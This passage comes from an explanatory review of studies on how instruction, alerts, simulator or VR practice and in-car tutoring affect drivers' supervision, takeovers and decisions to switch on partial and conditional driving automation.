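In the first experiment, 30 drivers received brief instructions to supervise the car and no reminders to look at the road. Eleven of them looked away or closed their eyes for more than eight seconds at least once, and one was asleep when the obstacle appeared. The car braked by itself for these drivers, so nobody crashed.

For the other 76 drivers, the car did not respond to the obstacle. Sixteen of them read a two-page manual before driving, which covered the car's limits and their responsibility for safety. The remaining 60 had half an hour of classroom-style training, usually between one day and two weeks before the drive. The training explained that the driver had to supervise and intervene, and that the car did not detect objects on the road. Videos showed drivers how to brake or steer round an obstacle that the car had missed. All 76 received reminders if they looked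 away too much, and half of the 60 also received reminders to hold the wheel.

| Instruction | Reminders | Obstacle | Drivers who crashed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manual | Eyes on the road | Bag | 5 of 16 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road | Car | 3 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Bag | 4 of 15 |
| Classroom training | Eyes on the road, hands on the wheel | Car | 5 of 15 |

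Of the 76 drivers, 21 (28%) crashed. The differences between the conditions were not statistically significant. Of the nine who crashed after being reminded to hold the wheel, seven had their hands on it in the final seconds.

Victor and colleagues describe all 21 as having crashed with their eyes on the obstacle, but according to their detailed results, about six had glanced away at some point in the last five seconds before reaching it. All of these were among the 16 who crashed after the classroom training. The five who crashed after reading the manual looked ahead throughout. Only about three of the 44 who avoided the obstacle had glanced away in that time. Inattention therefore probably contributed to some of the crashes, though it cannot explain those in which the driver looked ahead the whole time.

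Many of these drivers saw the obstacle and expected the car to deal with it. Victor and colleagues call this an expectation mismatch, because the car doesn't do what the driver expects. One driver recalled, "At first I thought, no it might handle this". If a driver has three seconds to act, waiting one second to see whether the car brakes uses up a third of that time. Eleven of the 16 who crashed after the classroom training said they had realised too late that they needed to act.

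After the event, drivers who crashed rated their trust in the car to handle it at 6.2 out of 7 on average, compared with 3.8 for the others. Those who crashed may have exaggerated their trust to explain why they did nothing. But several also mentioned how smoothly the car had kept its lane and distance, which had nothing to do with whether it could detect a bag. Seeing the car drive well for half an hour seems to have influenced their trust more than the half hour of instruction did.

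Even a failure during the drive did not always correct this impression. In the group that read the manual, the car drifted into the next lane halfway through the drive, and six of the 16 drivers did not intervene. Five of the 16 hit the bag 15 minutes later.

The experiments cannot show that the instructions were useless. Of the 76 drivers, 55 avoided the obstacle, most of them without difficulty. No group faced the obstacle without instructions in a car that would not brake, and such a group might have crashed more often. The setting may also have encouraged drivers to wait, because they knew they were in a test with a safety driver in the car, and some thought that hitting the object would probably not be dangerous. Volvo employees may also trust a Volvo more than other drivers would.

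Still, these drivers had learned about both the system's limits and their own responsibility, and their training had specifically covered objects on the road. The results probably differ from those of DeGuzman's simulator study partly because her drivers met a problem about every three minutes, straight after the lesson, and had little time to get used to a car that did everything right. Driving a Level 2 car on an ordinary motorway will usually be more like the long, uneventful drive on the test track.

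### Alerts during the drive

A statement before a drive can explain why the driver needs to watch, but the driver has to remember it at the right moment. An alert during the drive doesn't depend on memory, though it can only respond to what the car measures, such as where the driver's eyes are pointing or whether the steering wheel has moved.

Reminders seem to make long glances away from the road less common. On the test track, glances of more than two seconds typically made up 11.3% of all glances away from the road among drivers who had brief instructions and no reminders, and 7.0% among those who had the manual and reminders. No one in the second group looked away for more than eight seconds. The two groups also had different instructions, so the reminders may not account for the whole improvement.

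Over a longer period, drivers also learn how the alerts work. In a study for IIHS, Mueller and colleagues lent Tesla Model 3 cars to 14 people for a month. None had used partial automation before, and each received about 90 minutes of training. The cars had Autopilot software from 2021 and 2022, which checked for small steering wheel movements and did not monitor the driver with a camera.

If the system detected no movement, it displayed a message and a flashing blue light. A driver who did not respond heard a tone and then a more urgent one. If the driver still did not respond, the car slowed down and locked the driver out of the steering support for the rest of the trip. The driver could stop the sequence by nudging the wheel or turning a dial on it.

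In about 12,000 miles with Autopilot on, the drivers received 3,858 alerts, or roughly one every three miles. All but 72 ended at the first stage.

| Estimate | Week 1 | Week 4 |
|---|---|---|
| First-stage alerts per 1,000 miles | 262 | 331 |
| Escalated alerts per 1,000 miles | 4.2 | 1.5 |
| Length of a first-stage alert | 3.5 seconds | 3.1 seconds |

First-stage alerts became 26% more frequent and escalated ones 64% less frequent. Mueller and colleagues conclude that drivers had learned the system's timing and used the time before an alert escalated to do other things. Drivers also took their hands off the wheel again about a second sooner after an alert ended.

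The researchers examined the time during each alert and up to ten seconds before and after it. Around first-stage alerts, the share of time drivers spent with both hands off the wheel was 33 percentage points higher in the fourth week than in the first. The share spent looking away from both the road and the car's display rose by nine percentage points, as did the share spent on activities such as using a phone or eating. The drivers complied with the alerts more promptly but paid less attention around them. David Harkey, the president of IIHS, says that, as with any other training, people will nudge the wheel if they learn that doing so counts as paying attention.

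Steering-wheel movement was a poor measure of attention because an attentive driver could receive an alert and an inattentive one could dismiss it without looking up. In about half of the first-stage alerts with usable video, the driver already had at least one hand on the wheel when the alert began, but apparently wasn't moving it enough. Drivers stopped 126 of the alerts with a knee or another part of the body.

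It is harder to tell whether the drivers became less safe. Long glances away from the road are more dangerous than short ones, so replacing a few long lapses with many short ones could be an improvement. But IIHS points out that short lapses could become so frequent that the attention between them is worth little. The study did not measure attention over whole trips. It also had no comparison group without alerts, so some of the change may reflect growing comfort with the car. *Drivers let their focus slip as they get used to partial automation* describes an earlier IIHS study of Volvo's Pilot Assist, which requires hands on the wheel at all times. Once drivers were used to the system, the likelihood that they would let go of the wheel completely was over 12 times as high with it on as in manual driving.

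Stronger consequences, such as lockouts, may deter some people. Four of the 14 Tesla drivers were locked out of the system, 16 times in total, and only one of these lockouts came in the fourth week. Mueller and colleagues regard the decline as evidence that lockouts discourage misuse. But one driver accounted for 12 of the 16 lockouts, so the decline mostly reflects a change in that driver's behavior. Three of the four tried to switch the system back on after a lockout, perhaps because they had not understood the message.

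Tesla's switch to a cabin camera makes resting a knee on the wheel less useful for avoiding alerts. Drivers may also learn the camera's timing and look up just before the alert begins. The drivers on the Volvo track who watched the obstacle and waited for the car to act would have passed a camera's attention check.

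## Does practice prepare drivers to take over?

Most of the drivers on the Volvo test track had learned in a classroom how to brake or steer round an obstacle the car did not respond to. Other researchers have had drivers rehearse the takeover itself, usually in a simulator, and these drivers tend to take the wheel sooner the first time the car signals them to. There is much less evidence that practice helps when the car fails without warning or in a way the driver has never seen.

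### What practice can add to explanation

Suppose a driver has read that her Level 2 system may not cope with roadworks. Practice could help her recognise roadworks from a distance and link the sight to switching the system off. It could also make the sequence of actions familiar. Someone reading in a Level 3 car has to put down the book, look at the road, check the mirrors and find the wheel and pedals, and working out that order for the first time at 110 km/h takes time. In a simulator, a driver can also let the car drive into the cones without anyone getting hurt, which may convince her of the system's limits more than a manual would.

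The two levels call for different practice. At Level 3 the driver mainly needs the sequence, because the car's request usually supplies the cue. At Level 2, a well-rehearsed response is no use to someone who hasn't noticed the cones. (Training can also cover the earlier decision to switch the system on, the subject of Merriman, Revell and Plant, in *Training for the safe activation of AVs matters*.)

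### Knowledge, attitude and practice

In *Enhancing Novice Drivers' Takeover Behavior in Conditional Automated Driving*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026) tested a course for Level 3 drivers that they call KAP (knowledge, attitude and practice) training. They recruited 48 novice drivers in China, whose average age was 22. All had held a licence for less than a year, and none had used driver assistance.

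Every driver had a half-hour introduction and a practice drive with one takeover request. The researchers then divided them into three groups of 16. The baseline group learned only how to operate the system. A second group had lessons on knowledge and attitude, which covered the limits of Level 3, the effects of distraction, crashes involving automation, and the driver's legal responsibility under Chinese rules. The third group had the same lessons plus hands-on practice.

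Drivers practiced taking over in steps. They first stopped what they were doing and scanned the road. They then switched off the automation by braking, steering or pressing a button, and kept watching the traffic while deciding whether to brake, change lanes or accelerate. They rehearsed this four times in the simulator and heard after each attempt how quickly and accurately they had responded.

In the test, each driver received four takeover requests, each six or ten seconds before roadworks or thick fog. Until each request came, they did either sums at their own pace or a memory task at a pace set for them.

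| Compared with the baseline group | Knowledge and attitude | Knowledge, attitude and practice |
|---|---|---|
| Takeover | 0.85 seconds sooner | 0.82 seconds sooner |
| Average distance from the centre of the lane | No significant difference | 11 cm smaller |
| Workload, as rated by drivers from 0 to 20 | No significant difference | 2.4 points lower |
| Share of time looking at the side task before the request | 14.6 percentage points lower | 22.8 percentage points lower |
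| Trust in the automation | No significant difference | No significant difference |

Drivers in the practice group took over no faster than drivers who had only the lessons, but they reported a lower workload. They steered more steadily than the baseline group, though not significantly more steadily than the lessons-only group, so it is uncertain how much of the improvement came from practice.

Wang and colleagues suggest that the gains from KAP training came more from procedural skill than from changes in trust, because trust was similar in all three groups. The lower workload fits that explanation, but the faster takeovers do not, because drivers achieved them without the practice module. With 16 drivers in each group, the researchers could also easily have missed a modest difference in trust.

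Attention may explain the faster takeovers better. Drivers in both trained groups spent more time looking at the road before the request, and someone who is already looking at the road can respond sooner. The practice group also completed fewer sums than either of the other groups, so these drivers gave up some of the convenience that Level 3 offers. Their lessons had included a warning about neglecting their "supervisory duties", a phrase that better describes the driver's job at Level 2. Teaching people to treat a Level 3 car like a Level 2 car may well make them safer, but that is different from teaching them to take over well after they have stopped watching.

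Practice widened the area that drivers scanned while they did sums at their own pace, but not while they did the memory task. This limit matters for anyone who works in the car, because a driver can pause an email to check the mirrors, but a video call continues while they look away.

### Check, assess, take over

Drivers can also pick up bad habits through practice. Researchers at the University of Nottingham had people commute in a simulated Level 3 car for a week. The drivers got better at steering just after a takeover, without any instruction. But they made less effort to find out what was happening around them, and each day they kept using their phones and laptops for longer after the car signalled them to prepare to drive.

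Shaw, Large and Burnett (2020), in *Driver Training for Future Automated Vehicles*, describe this earlier study and the routine they designed in response. They call it CHAT, for "check, assess, takeover", and the driver follows it when a Level 3 car issues a takeover request:

1. **Check.** Drivers check themselves first, since they may have moved the seat back or have a laptop on their knees. They then check for hazards and look in all the mirrors and the blind spot.
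2. **Assess.** They assess their position, the road, the situation and the next step. If the next step is to leave at an exit, for example, they need to know whether there is a gap in the inside lane.
3. **Take over.** Only then do they turn to the steering wheel and pedals.

Shaw and colleagues hope that drivers will come to do this automatically, as learners in Britain do with "mirror, signal, manoeuvre". They taught it through a 15-minute narrated presentation. The first half explained the levels of automation and the driver's role. The second half was a mental rehearsal, without a steering wheel. Trainees looked at an overhead picture of traffic, worked out what they would need to check, and heard an expert's commentary on the same scene.

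Eleven drivers took this course, and 13 spent the same 15 minutes reading a manual adapted from Tesla's. Both groups then had a five-minute practice drive that included a takeover. In the main drive, they could do whatever they liked for about ten minutes while the car drove. The car then gave them about a minute's notice to prepare, and at the same moment another car came up close behind. After taking over, they had to move into the inside lane and leave at the next exit.

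| | CHAT | Manual |
|---|---|---|
| First glance at the road after the notice | 7.3 seconds | 21.3 seconds |
| Further time before they finally left their own task | 1.8 seconds | 11.2 seconds |
| Mirror checks between the notice and taking over | 9.2 | 1.0 |
| Drivers who saw the car behind | 10 of 11 | 3 of 13 |
| Pause before starting to change lanes | 4.3 seconds | 2.2 seconds |

Some of the gap in first glances may be due to chance, because five of the CHAT drivers and three of the others were not doing anything else when the notice came. The number of mirror checks is also what one would expect from people who had just been told to check their mirrors. The CHAT drivers' awareness of the car behind is more persuasive evidence, because it shows that they took in what was there. One driver in the manual group looked in the mirror and did not notice the car.

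The extra care had no measurable effect on how steadily drivers then steered, how sharply they accelerated or how close they came to other vehicles. However, the simulator gave careful drivers little chance to benefit. The car behind dropped back as soon as the driver took over, so drivers who had not noticed it never had to deal with it.

The CHAT drivers looked up sooner but took longer to change lanes. With a minute's notice, two extra seconds make almost no difference, and drivers probably use them well. Reaction time, the usual measure in this field, would make the slower lane change look worse. By that measure, a driver who takes the wheel within two seconds gets an excellent score even if he then steers into a lorry in his blind spot.

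Shaw and colleagues interpret the longer pause before the lane change as caution, but waiting longer is not always safer, because traffic keeps moving after the driver checks the mirror. A car behind that is travelling 10 metres per second faster would be about 20 metres closer after two more seconds. The CHAT drivers reduced this risk by checking their mirrors more often during the lane change as well.

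The full routine also takes too long in an emergency. It has eight items to check or assess, so at one second each, a driver would need eight seconds before touching the wheel. The shorter warning in the KAP experiment lasted six seconds, and the drivers on the Volvo track had even less time. CHAT therefore suits planned takeovers, such as the one before an exit. For sudden takeovers, drivers need a shorter response, probably one that starts with braking. They also need to know when to use each response, which Shaw and colleagues did not test.

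### Video, headset or simulator?

In *Familiarization tours for first-time users of highly automated cars*, Ebnali, Lamb and Fathi (2020) compared three versions of an hour-long introduction to the car. All three covered the car's sensors and limits, the dangers of distraction and overtrust, and how to take over from the automation and hand control back. One group watched a video. Two groups practised in virtual-reality headsets, one with a game controller and the other with a steering wheel and pedals. A fourth group had no introduction. Each group had 21 people, mostly students.

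They all then drove a simulated Level 3 car, which asked them three times to take over within ten seconds because a vehicle was blocking the lane:

| Preparation | Score on a knowledge test | Time to the first urgent takeover |
|---|---|---|
| None | 32% | 4.6 seconds |
| Video | 46% | 3.7 seconds |
| Headset and game controller | 63% | 2.9 seconds |
| Headset, wheel and pedals | 66% | 2.8 seconds |

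The two headset groups did not differ significantly in either respect, so a game controller was good enough for learning to respond quickly. But after the first takeover, only those who had practised with a wheel and pedals kept a steadier position in the lane than the other groups, so the controller was not good enough for learning to steer.

None of these advantages lasted. By the second urgent request, takeover times no longer differed significantly between the groups, and the difference in steering disappeared after the second takeover. People with no preparation caught up by taking over once or twice. The tour therefore mostly lets drivers make their clumsy first attempt in the showroom instead of on the road. That could still be worth an hour, because at 110 km/h the difference of 1.8 seconds between the slowest and fastest groups amounts to 55 metres. But even the unprepared drivers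 took over in less than half the time available on average, and the tours had no significant overall effect on how close drivers came to a collision.

Of those who practised in a headset with the wheel and pedals, 43% reported moderate or severe disorientation and 38% reported dizziness. A dealer would therefore be unwise to let customers drive straight after this training.

*Light Virtual Reality Systems for the Training of Conditionally Automated Vehicle Drivers* (Sportillo, Paljic and colleagues, 2018) found much the same pattern in an earlier experiment with 60 people, which involved the French carmaker PSA. One group read a manual of eight slides. The others followed an interactive lesson, either in a simulator built from a real car cockpit or with a headset and racing wheel, a setup that would fit more easily in a dealership. In a test drive in a more elaborate simulator, the people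 who had read the manual needed 5.15 seconds to take over, compared with 3.17 for the cockpit group and 3.16 for the headset group.

The cheap equipment was therefore as good as the expensive equipment, at least for takeover speed. The comparison with the manual is less informative about equipment, because the manual group had not performed a takeover before the test. They may have taken two seconds longer only because it was their first attempt. All the drivers managed to take over, including those who had read the slides.

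Experience outside a training course also seems to help, although the evidence is weaker. *Decoding Driver Takeover Behaviour in Conditional Automation with Immersive Virtual Reality* (2024), which covers 304 takeovers by 104 people, reports a lower risk of slow, unsafe takeovers among drivers who already had experience of changing between automated and manual driving. These drivers may have differed from the others in other ways. The experienced drivers found takeovers less demanding than novices did when they began the takeover themselves, but about as demanding when the car required it.

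### Practising the decision at Level 2

In all of these training experiments, the car alerted the driver when it was time to take over. In *Training to Improve Drivers’ Behavior When Partial Driving Automation Fails*, Roberts and Ebadi (2020) addressed the harder case of Level 2, where drivers have to recognise for themselves that the car has reached the limit of its operational design domain (ODD). Their PowerPoint programme at the University of Massachusetts Amherst follows the "mistake, mentoring, mastery" method, which researchers had already used to teach drivers to anticipate hazards in ordinary driving.

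The trainee sees a road scene from the driver's seat as a series of seven pictures, each lasting two seconds, and clicks a button to take over from the system. A trainee who fails to click before, say, a stretch of worn lane markings has made the mistake. The mentoring is a message explaining why the system could not cope there. The trainee then tries again, with up to three attempts at each scene, and mastery means getting it right. Trainees who click correctly must also give their reason, and the programme corrects them if it is wrong. Half of the 14 scenes require no takeover, so trainees cannot succeed by clicking every time.

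Roberts and Ebadi assigned 36 drivers, mostly in their early twenties, to this interactive programme or one of two others. One group read the relevant parts of an owner's manual and took a quiz on them. The placebo group learned about unrelated features, such as parking sensors. All the drivers then drove through ten situations in a simulator, seven of which required a takeover. Drivers from the interactive programme took over successfully 92% of the time, compared with 27% for the manual group and 24% for the placebo group.

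This is a far larger effect than any in the AAA Foundation experiments. One likely reason is that Roberts and Ebadi's trainees practised the same decision they would face in the simulator, instead of learning facts and having to work out the decision from them. Unlike the AAA Foundation experiments, their study also included a group that learned nothing about the system's limits and read about parking sensors instead. Drivers who only read about the limits did barely better than this group.

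Another reason is that the test closely resembled the training. Roberts and Ebadi drew both from the same categories, such as curves, junctions, cyclists and roadworks. Some details changed. For example, a cyclist crossed the road in training but rode along the edge of the lane in the test. But the written descriptions of the roadworks and of an oversized lorry are identical in both. The drivers may have learned to recognise these seven kinds of scene without learning to judge a new kind.

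It is also uncertain whether the trained drivers learned to tell when a takeover was unnecessary. Roberts and Ebadi report that training did not make drivers oversensitive, but the three test situations that required no takeover contained no hazards. A driver who took over whenever anything looked unusual would have scored perfectly. A stricter test would include situations that look difficult but that the system can handle, like the moderate motorway curve in the first AAA Foundation experiment.

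### Learning from failures

The Massachusetts programme lets people make mistakes, but in still pictures. A trainer can go further by letting the automation fail while the learner is relying on it. Psychologists at the Berlin Institute of Technology tried this in the 2000s with a simulated spacecraft life-support system. An automated aid raised the alarm when something went wrong, diagnosed the fault and recommended a repair. The operator could check whether the aid was right by looking up readings such as tank levels and gas flows.

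In the first of two experiments by Manzey, Bahner and Hüper, a diagnostic aid gave some people false diagnoses during training, while a comparison group only heard that the aid might fail. Those who had experienced the false diagnoses later checked the aid's diagnoses more thoroughly, but they did not check the system more often when the aid indicated that all was well.

Bahner, Elepfandt and Manzey (2008), in *Misuse of Diagnostic Aids in Process Control*, then tested the opposite kind of failure with 24 engineering students. They warned all the students that the aid could fail and told them to cross-check it. For half of the students, the aid also missed two of the ten faults during training. Everyone then worked with the aid for 100 minutes. It handled nine faults correctly before missing one.

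Of those who had only received the warning, 80% failed to notice this missed fault in time, compared with 18% of those who had experienced misses in training. When the aid missed another fault later in the session, the figures were 22% and 18%. Experiencing one real failure had apparently prepared the warned group better than the warning had. Ebnali's unprepared drivers also caught up after one takeover, but in this study nothing alerted the operator.

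In the last fault, the aid raised the alarm correctly but, for the first time, gave a false diagnosis, and 74% of participants followed it. Those who had experienced missed faults in training were just as likely to follow it as the others. Their training had taught them to distrust the aid's alarms but not its diagnoses. A fifth of those who followed the false diagnosis had looked up every reading needed to show that it was wrong, so checking did not always prevent the error.

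In a car, a missed fault is like the software failing to register a lorry, and a false diagnosis is like the software following old lane markings into roadworks. Practice with the first may not prepare a driver for the second. The results from the Volvo track are consistent with this, since some drivers whose car had drifted out of its lane still hit the obstacle later. But everyone in that group had experienced the drift, so there is no way to tell how many would have crashed without it.

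The Berlin results suggest that learners should experience a failure of each of the automation's main functions. That is manageable for an aid with two functions, but for a car it starts to resemble the long lists of limits that drivers forget. A few failures each of steering, braking and detection might still cover many of those limits. More general lessons may also carry over better to new situations, as the lesson of DeGuzman's video about responsibility carried over to events the video had not shown.

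The review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation* is less hopeful, concluding that complacency affects experts as well as novices when they have several tasks to do at once, and "cannot be overcome with simple practice". The Berlin experiments do not really contradict this. Practice with an aid that always works gives people no reason to check it, and practice with failures made people check more but did not prevent all their errors.

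### From the simulator to the road

Almost all of these researchers trained people and tested them on the same day in a simulator. But for *Assessing the Effectiveness of Driver Training Interventions in Improving Safe Engagement*, Zhang, Guo and colleagues (2025) tested 36 middle-aged and older drivers on real roads in Michigan within a week of their training. None had used adaptive cruise control or lane-keeping assistance before. One group read owner's manuals, and another studied a clearer summary with pictures on a tablet. The third practised in a simulator with eight situations that the systems may not handle, including a motorcycle, a stationary vehicle, fog and a lane closure.

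Simulator practice had no clear advantage. Immediately after training, the simulator group had improved less on true-or-false questions than the manual group, though the difference was no longer significant after the road drive. On the road, the simulator group switched the systems on about as often as the manual group, while the tablet group did so about 1.4 times as often as the manual group.

The tablet group used the systems more often, which the researchers regard as safer engagement, but a count of button presses does not establish that. They did not measure whether drivers switched the systems off in the right places or how well they took over. An experimenter also sat in the car and could answer questions. The drive lasted about 37 minutes, mostly on motorways, and the researchers did not stage any of the situations that the simulator group had practised. So the study does not support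 the idea that simulator practice carries over to the road, but it was a poor test of whether practised drivers would respond better to a stationary vehicle or a closed lane.

Nor did training in a real car clearly carry over to a simulator in the experiments by Zhang, Kim and Brennan.

The delay between training and an emergency may be a bigger obstacle than the difference between a simulator and a road. Drivers of a Level 3 car would practise planned takeovers every time they reached their exit. Urgent takeovers are rare, and Ebnali and colleagues doubt that drivers will meet enough of them for the response to become automatic. They suggest refresher sessions, either in the car or at a driving school. Nobody in these experiments had to take over in an emergency more than a week after training, but someone who practises on the day they buy a car may not need the skill for months.

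## Can drivers learn to judge when the system may be switched on?

Emergency takeovers are rare, but a Level 2 driver may decide several times in an ordinary trip whether to switch the system on. Training can make drivers less likely to switch it on where it should not be used, but it is harder to tell whether they have learned to judge the road or have just become more cautious.

### A decision before anything goes wrong

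Drivers usually take over in response to a cue, such as an alert or the car drifting out of its lane. They have no such cue when deciding whether to switch the system on, because they are still driving by hand and the automation has had no chance to fail. They have to compare the road, weather and traffic with the operational design domain (ODD), and also predict whether conditions will stay suitable for the next few kilometres. However, they have more time, since they can keep driving and decide later if they are unsure. Leaving the system off usually means losing only some convenience.

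In *What does an Automated Vehicle class as a hazard?*, Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023) divide the judgement into three tasks: scanning the road, spotting hazards, and knowing whether the automation can handle them. Learner drivers in Britain already practise the first two for their hazard perception test. The third is new, because some things that people handle easily are hazards for the car.

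For example, suppose a driver joins a quiet British motorway in the imaginary car that these Southampton researchers used in their study:

| Condition | Where the system works | The road now | Met? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Road type | Motorway or other dual carriageway | Motorway | Yes |
| Speed | 50–70 mph | 65 mph | Yes |
| Weather | Dry and dull, light rain or moderate sun | Dry and cloudy | Yes |
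| Road surface | Dry and undamaged, with clear lane markings | Dry and smooth, but the markings have worn away | No |
| Shape of the road | Mainly straight | Straight | Yes |

On a quiet, straight road without lane markings, four of the five conditions hold, but the driver should leave the system off because all five must hold at once. The missing markings are easy to overlook because a person can drive comfortably without them. When Merriman and colleagues showed untrained drivers a video clip of a motorway with poor markings, 46 of the 48 in each group thought it was safe to switch the system on. They gave reasons such as "good visibility" and "little traffic", which are good reasons for a person to feel safe but have nothing to do with whether the car can find its lane.

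The imaginary car was partly Level 4, so in good conditions it could bring itself to a safe stop if nobody took over. SAE expects Level 4 systems to prevent their use outside the conditions they are designed for. Merriman and colleagues doubt that early versions will detect every unsuitable road, so they want drivers to be able to judge for themselves. In their experiments, the car never prevented drivers from switching the system on, so they faced the same decision as at Level 2.

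### Twenty clips of everyday roads

In the online programme, drivers first read about the five kinds of condition and about clues that a hazard is coming, such as road signs. They then watched 20 clips of real roads, each 20 to 50 seconds long. After each clip, they rated how reliable the automation would be, decided whether to switch it on, and explained why. They then read feedback that gave the right answer and listed the hazards they should have seen.

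In a study by Merriman and colleagues, 48 drivers read a nine-page owner's manual and took this programme, while another 48 only read the manual. They matched the drivers in pairs by age, by how far they thought events on the road depended on their own driving, and where possible by gender. Everyone took a 20-clip test before training and another with different clips afterwards, without feedback.

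| | Manual and video programme | Manual only |
|---|---|---|
| Correct decisions before training, out of 20 | 9.8 | 11.1 |
| Correct decisions after training, out of 20 | 17.8 | 13.9 |
| Change in trust, on a scale from 35 to 175 | −7.5 | −4.4 |

The video group improved nearly three times as much as the other group, a difference very unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.001). Trust fell in both groups, with no significant difference between them (p = 0.19).

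However, the system should have stayed off in 17 of the 20 clips in each test. A driver who answered "no" every time would have scored 17, almost the same as the video group's average. The training clips had the same proportion of unsuitable roads, so the feedback could have taught drivers that the answer is nearly always "no". Merriman and colleagues report only total scores, so it is unclear whether drivers still recognised the three suitable roads.

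The drivers' explanations are better evidence that they learned something specific, because someone who had only learned to answer "no" would have had trouble giving the right reason. After training, 39 of the 48 drivers in the video group gave the poor lane markings in a new clip as their reason for leaving the system off, compared with 24 of the 48 who only read the manual.

### From video clips to a simulator

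Drivers watching the clips had no time limit and did not have to drive. Merriman, Revell and Plant (2023), in *Training for the safe activation of Automated Vehicles matters*, tested the programme in a simulator as part of a package called L4DTP, which also taught drivers the acronym RUDPA, for "recognise, understand, decide, prepare, act". A driver recognises and understands the alert that automation is available, decides whether the road is suitable, prepares by moving into the left-hand lane, and then switches the system on.

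Fifteen drivers took the package, which lasted about 45 minutes. Another 15 had the same time to read the manual, though most finished in about 15 minutes. The remaining 15 had no training and heard only a description of what the automation could do. In each of five motorway drives, an alert announced that the automation was available, and the driver had two minutes to decide whether to switch it on. The researchers told everyone that the car would always offer the automation, so an offer did not mean the road was suitable.

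| Drivers who switched the system on, out of 15 | Suitable? | No training | Manual | L4DTP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Quiet rural motorway | Yes | 13 | 11 | 13 |
| Busier urban motorway | Yes | 14 | 13 | 14 |
| Potholes | No | 11 | 8 | 10 |
| Debris on the road | No | 6 | 5 | 3 |
| Glare | No | 12 | 1 | 2 |

Untrained drivers switched the system on in 29 of the 45 drives where they should have left it off, compared with 14 for the manual group and 15 for the L4DTP group. Both differences were statistically significant. The L4DTP group switched the system on in 27 of the 30 suitable drives, as often as the untrained group, so these drivers had not just learned to leave it off.

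Most of the benefit of training appeared in the drives with glare. In the drives with potholes or debris, the untrained group made 17 incorrect activations and each of the trained groups made 13. Training may therefore have taught drivers one surprising fact, that bright light can make the car's cameras fail, more than it taught them to judge roads in general.

The video programme also lost its advantage over the manual, as the two groups made almost the same number of correct decisions (p = 0.89). Manuals did better here than Roberts and Ebadi found. The Southampton drivers had read the manual just before the test, with time set aside for it, and then had two minutes for each decision. Few owners read their manual this carefully. Of the drivers in this study who had read any of their own car's manual, only 10% had read all of it.

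Untrained drivers often judged the car by their own abilities. Some decided that if they could see through the glare, so could the automation, and others thought its sensors would see better than they could. Where the road had potholes, seven untrained drivers mentioned the damaged surface but switched the system on anyway. The ten L4DTP drivers who made the same mistake did not mention the surface. They may not have noticed it, or may have noticed it without connecting it with the training. Merriman and colleagues say eye tracking would be needed to find out. Most of the drivers who wrongly switched the system on when there was debris had noticed the first obstacle, but they switched it on once they were past, without considering that there might be more.

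Merriman and colleagues used the drivers' explanations to assess their mental models. On the busier motorway, 13 drivers in the L4DTP group gave suitable weather as a reason for switching the system on, compared with four in the manual group and two in the untrained group. But the L4DTP group had just practised explaining 20 such decisions, so they may have been better at listing conditions without being better at judging them.

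Of six workload measures, only mental demand differed significantly between groups. The L4DTP group found the decisions significantly less mentally demanding than the manual group did (p = 0.007), but did not differ significantly from the untrained group. Trust rose slightly without training and fell slightly with it, but these differences could easily be due to chance (p = 0.58).

Some of the "incorrect" decisions were arguably sensible. Several drivers left the system off on the suitable motorways because of heavy traffic or another driver's erratic behaviour, although neither was outside the system's domain. Merriman and colleagues suggest that future tests should accept such decisions and that drivers should be trained to leave the system off whenever they think the road is unsafe.

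### Learning during ordinary drives

A lesson before the first drive has to cover conditions that the driver may not meet for months. Boelhouwer, van den Beukel and colleagues (2020), in *Supporting Drivers of Partially Automated Cars through an Adaptive Digital In-Car Tutor*, proposed spreading the lesson over ordinary trips. Their Digital In-Car Tutor uses a recorded voice and pictures projected on the windscreen, and teaches one function at a time:

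1. While the driver is steering by hand on an easy road, the tutor explains what the function does and where it may not work.
2. The driver tries the function when they think it is safe.
3. As a relevant situation approaches, such as fog, the tutor mentions the limit that applies. It never tells the driver whether to switch the automation on or off.
4. Once the road is easy again, the tutor explains whether the driver's decision was right.

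The tutor introduces the next function after the driver has used the current one safely for some distance, perhaps 500 km. It keeps its messages short in demanding traffic.

Boelhouwer and colleagues tested a prototype of the tutor in a simulator at the University of Twente in the Netherlands. The 38 participants drove a Level 2 car with five automated functions, and the automation could cope with half of the situations in each session. Half of the participants had the tutor during the first session, and the others spent ten minutes reading a brochure with the same information. A second session followed after a short break and a third after two weeks, both without the tutor. Only 11 people from each group returned for the third.

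| Share of situations | Group | Session 1 | Session 2 | Session 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automation on when unsafe | Brochure | 28% | 21% | 14% |
| | Tutor | 14% | 16% | 5% |
| Automation off when it could cope | Brochure | 40% | 21% | 16% |
| | Tutor | 35% | 18% | 34% |

Across the three sessions combined, the tutor group was significantly less likely to leave the automation on when it was unsafe (p = 0.03). The difference was significant on its own only in the first session, when the tutor was still reminding drivers of the relevant limit just before they needed it. The tutor group also had fewer collisions in every session, but these differences could be due to chance.

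In the third session, the tutor group left the automation off unnecessarily about twice as often as the brochure group (15 times against 7, p = 0.049). Boelhouwer and colleagues call this possible under-trust and suggest that the tutor's repeated warnings made drivers more cautious.

The change is clearer in the signal detection measures that DeGuzman and Donmez used. By a rough calculation from the group totals, sensitivity (*d*′) in the first session was about 1.5 with the tutor and 0.8 with the brochure. By the third session, it was about 2.1 in both groups. The brochure group had caught up in telling suitable situations from unsuitable ones, while the tutor group had become more inclined to switch off (a *c* of about −0.6, compared with −0.1). These figures are uncertain because there were so few drivers, but they suggest that the tutor's lasting effect was to make drivers more cautious.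 That may be a good trade-off at Level 2, where an unnecessary switch-off does little harm and an unsafe activation can kill someone.

Drivers who knew the system's limits could still misjudge when to use it. In the second session, 20 of the 38 drivers turned the automation off at a junction that the car could handle. Several explained that nearby houses might block the cameras' view. This was reasonable given what they had learned, but nobody had told them the cameras' range.

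Drivers also have to be willing to use a tutor. The AAA Foundation's *Driving with Partial Driving Automation Systems* (2025) describes an on-road study in which drivers of a Ford could play short interactive lessons at set points along a 107-mile route. The lessons were voluntary, and more than 80% of the drivers offered them completed most or all of them. The researchers had chosen quiet, straight stretches for the lessons, which would be harder to arrange on an owner's everyday trips. They did not test whether the lessons improved drivers' decisions.

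### Previewing what the car would do

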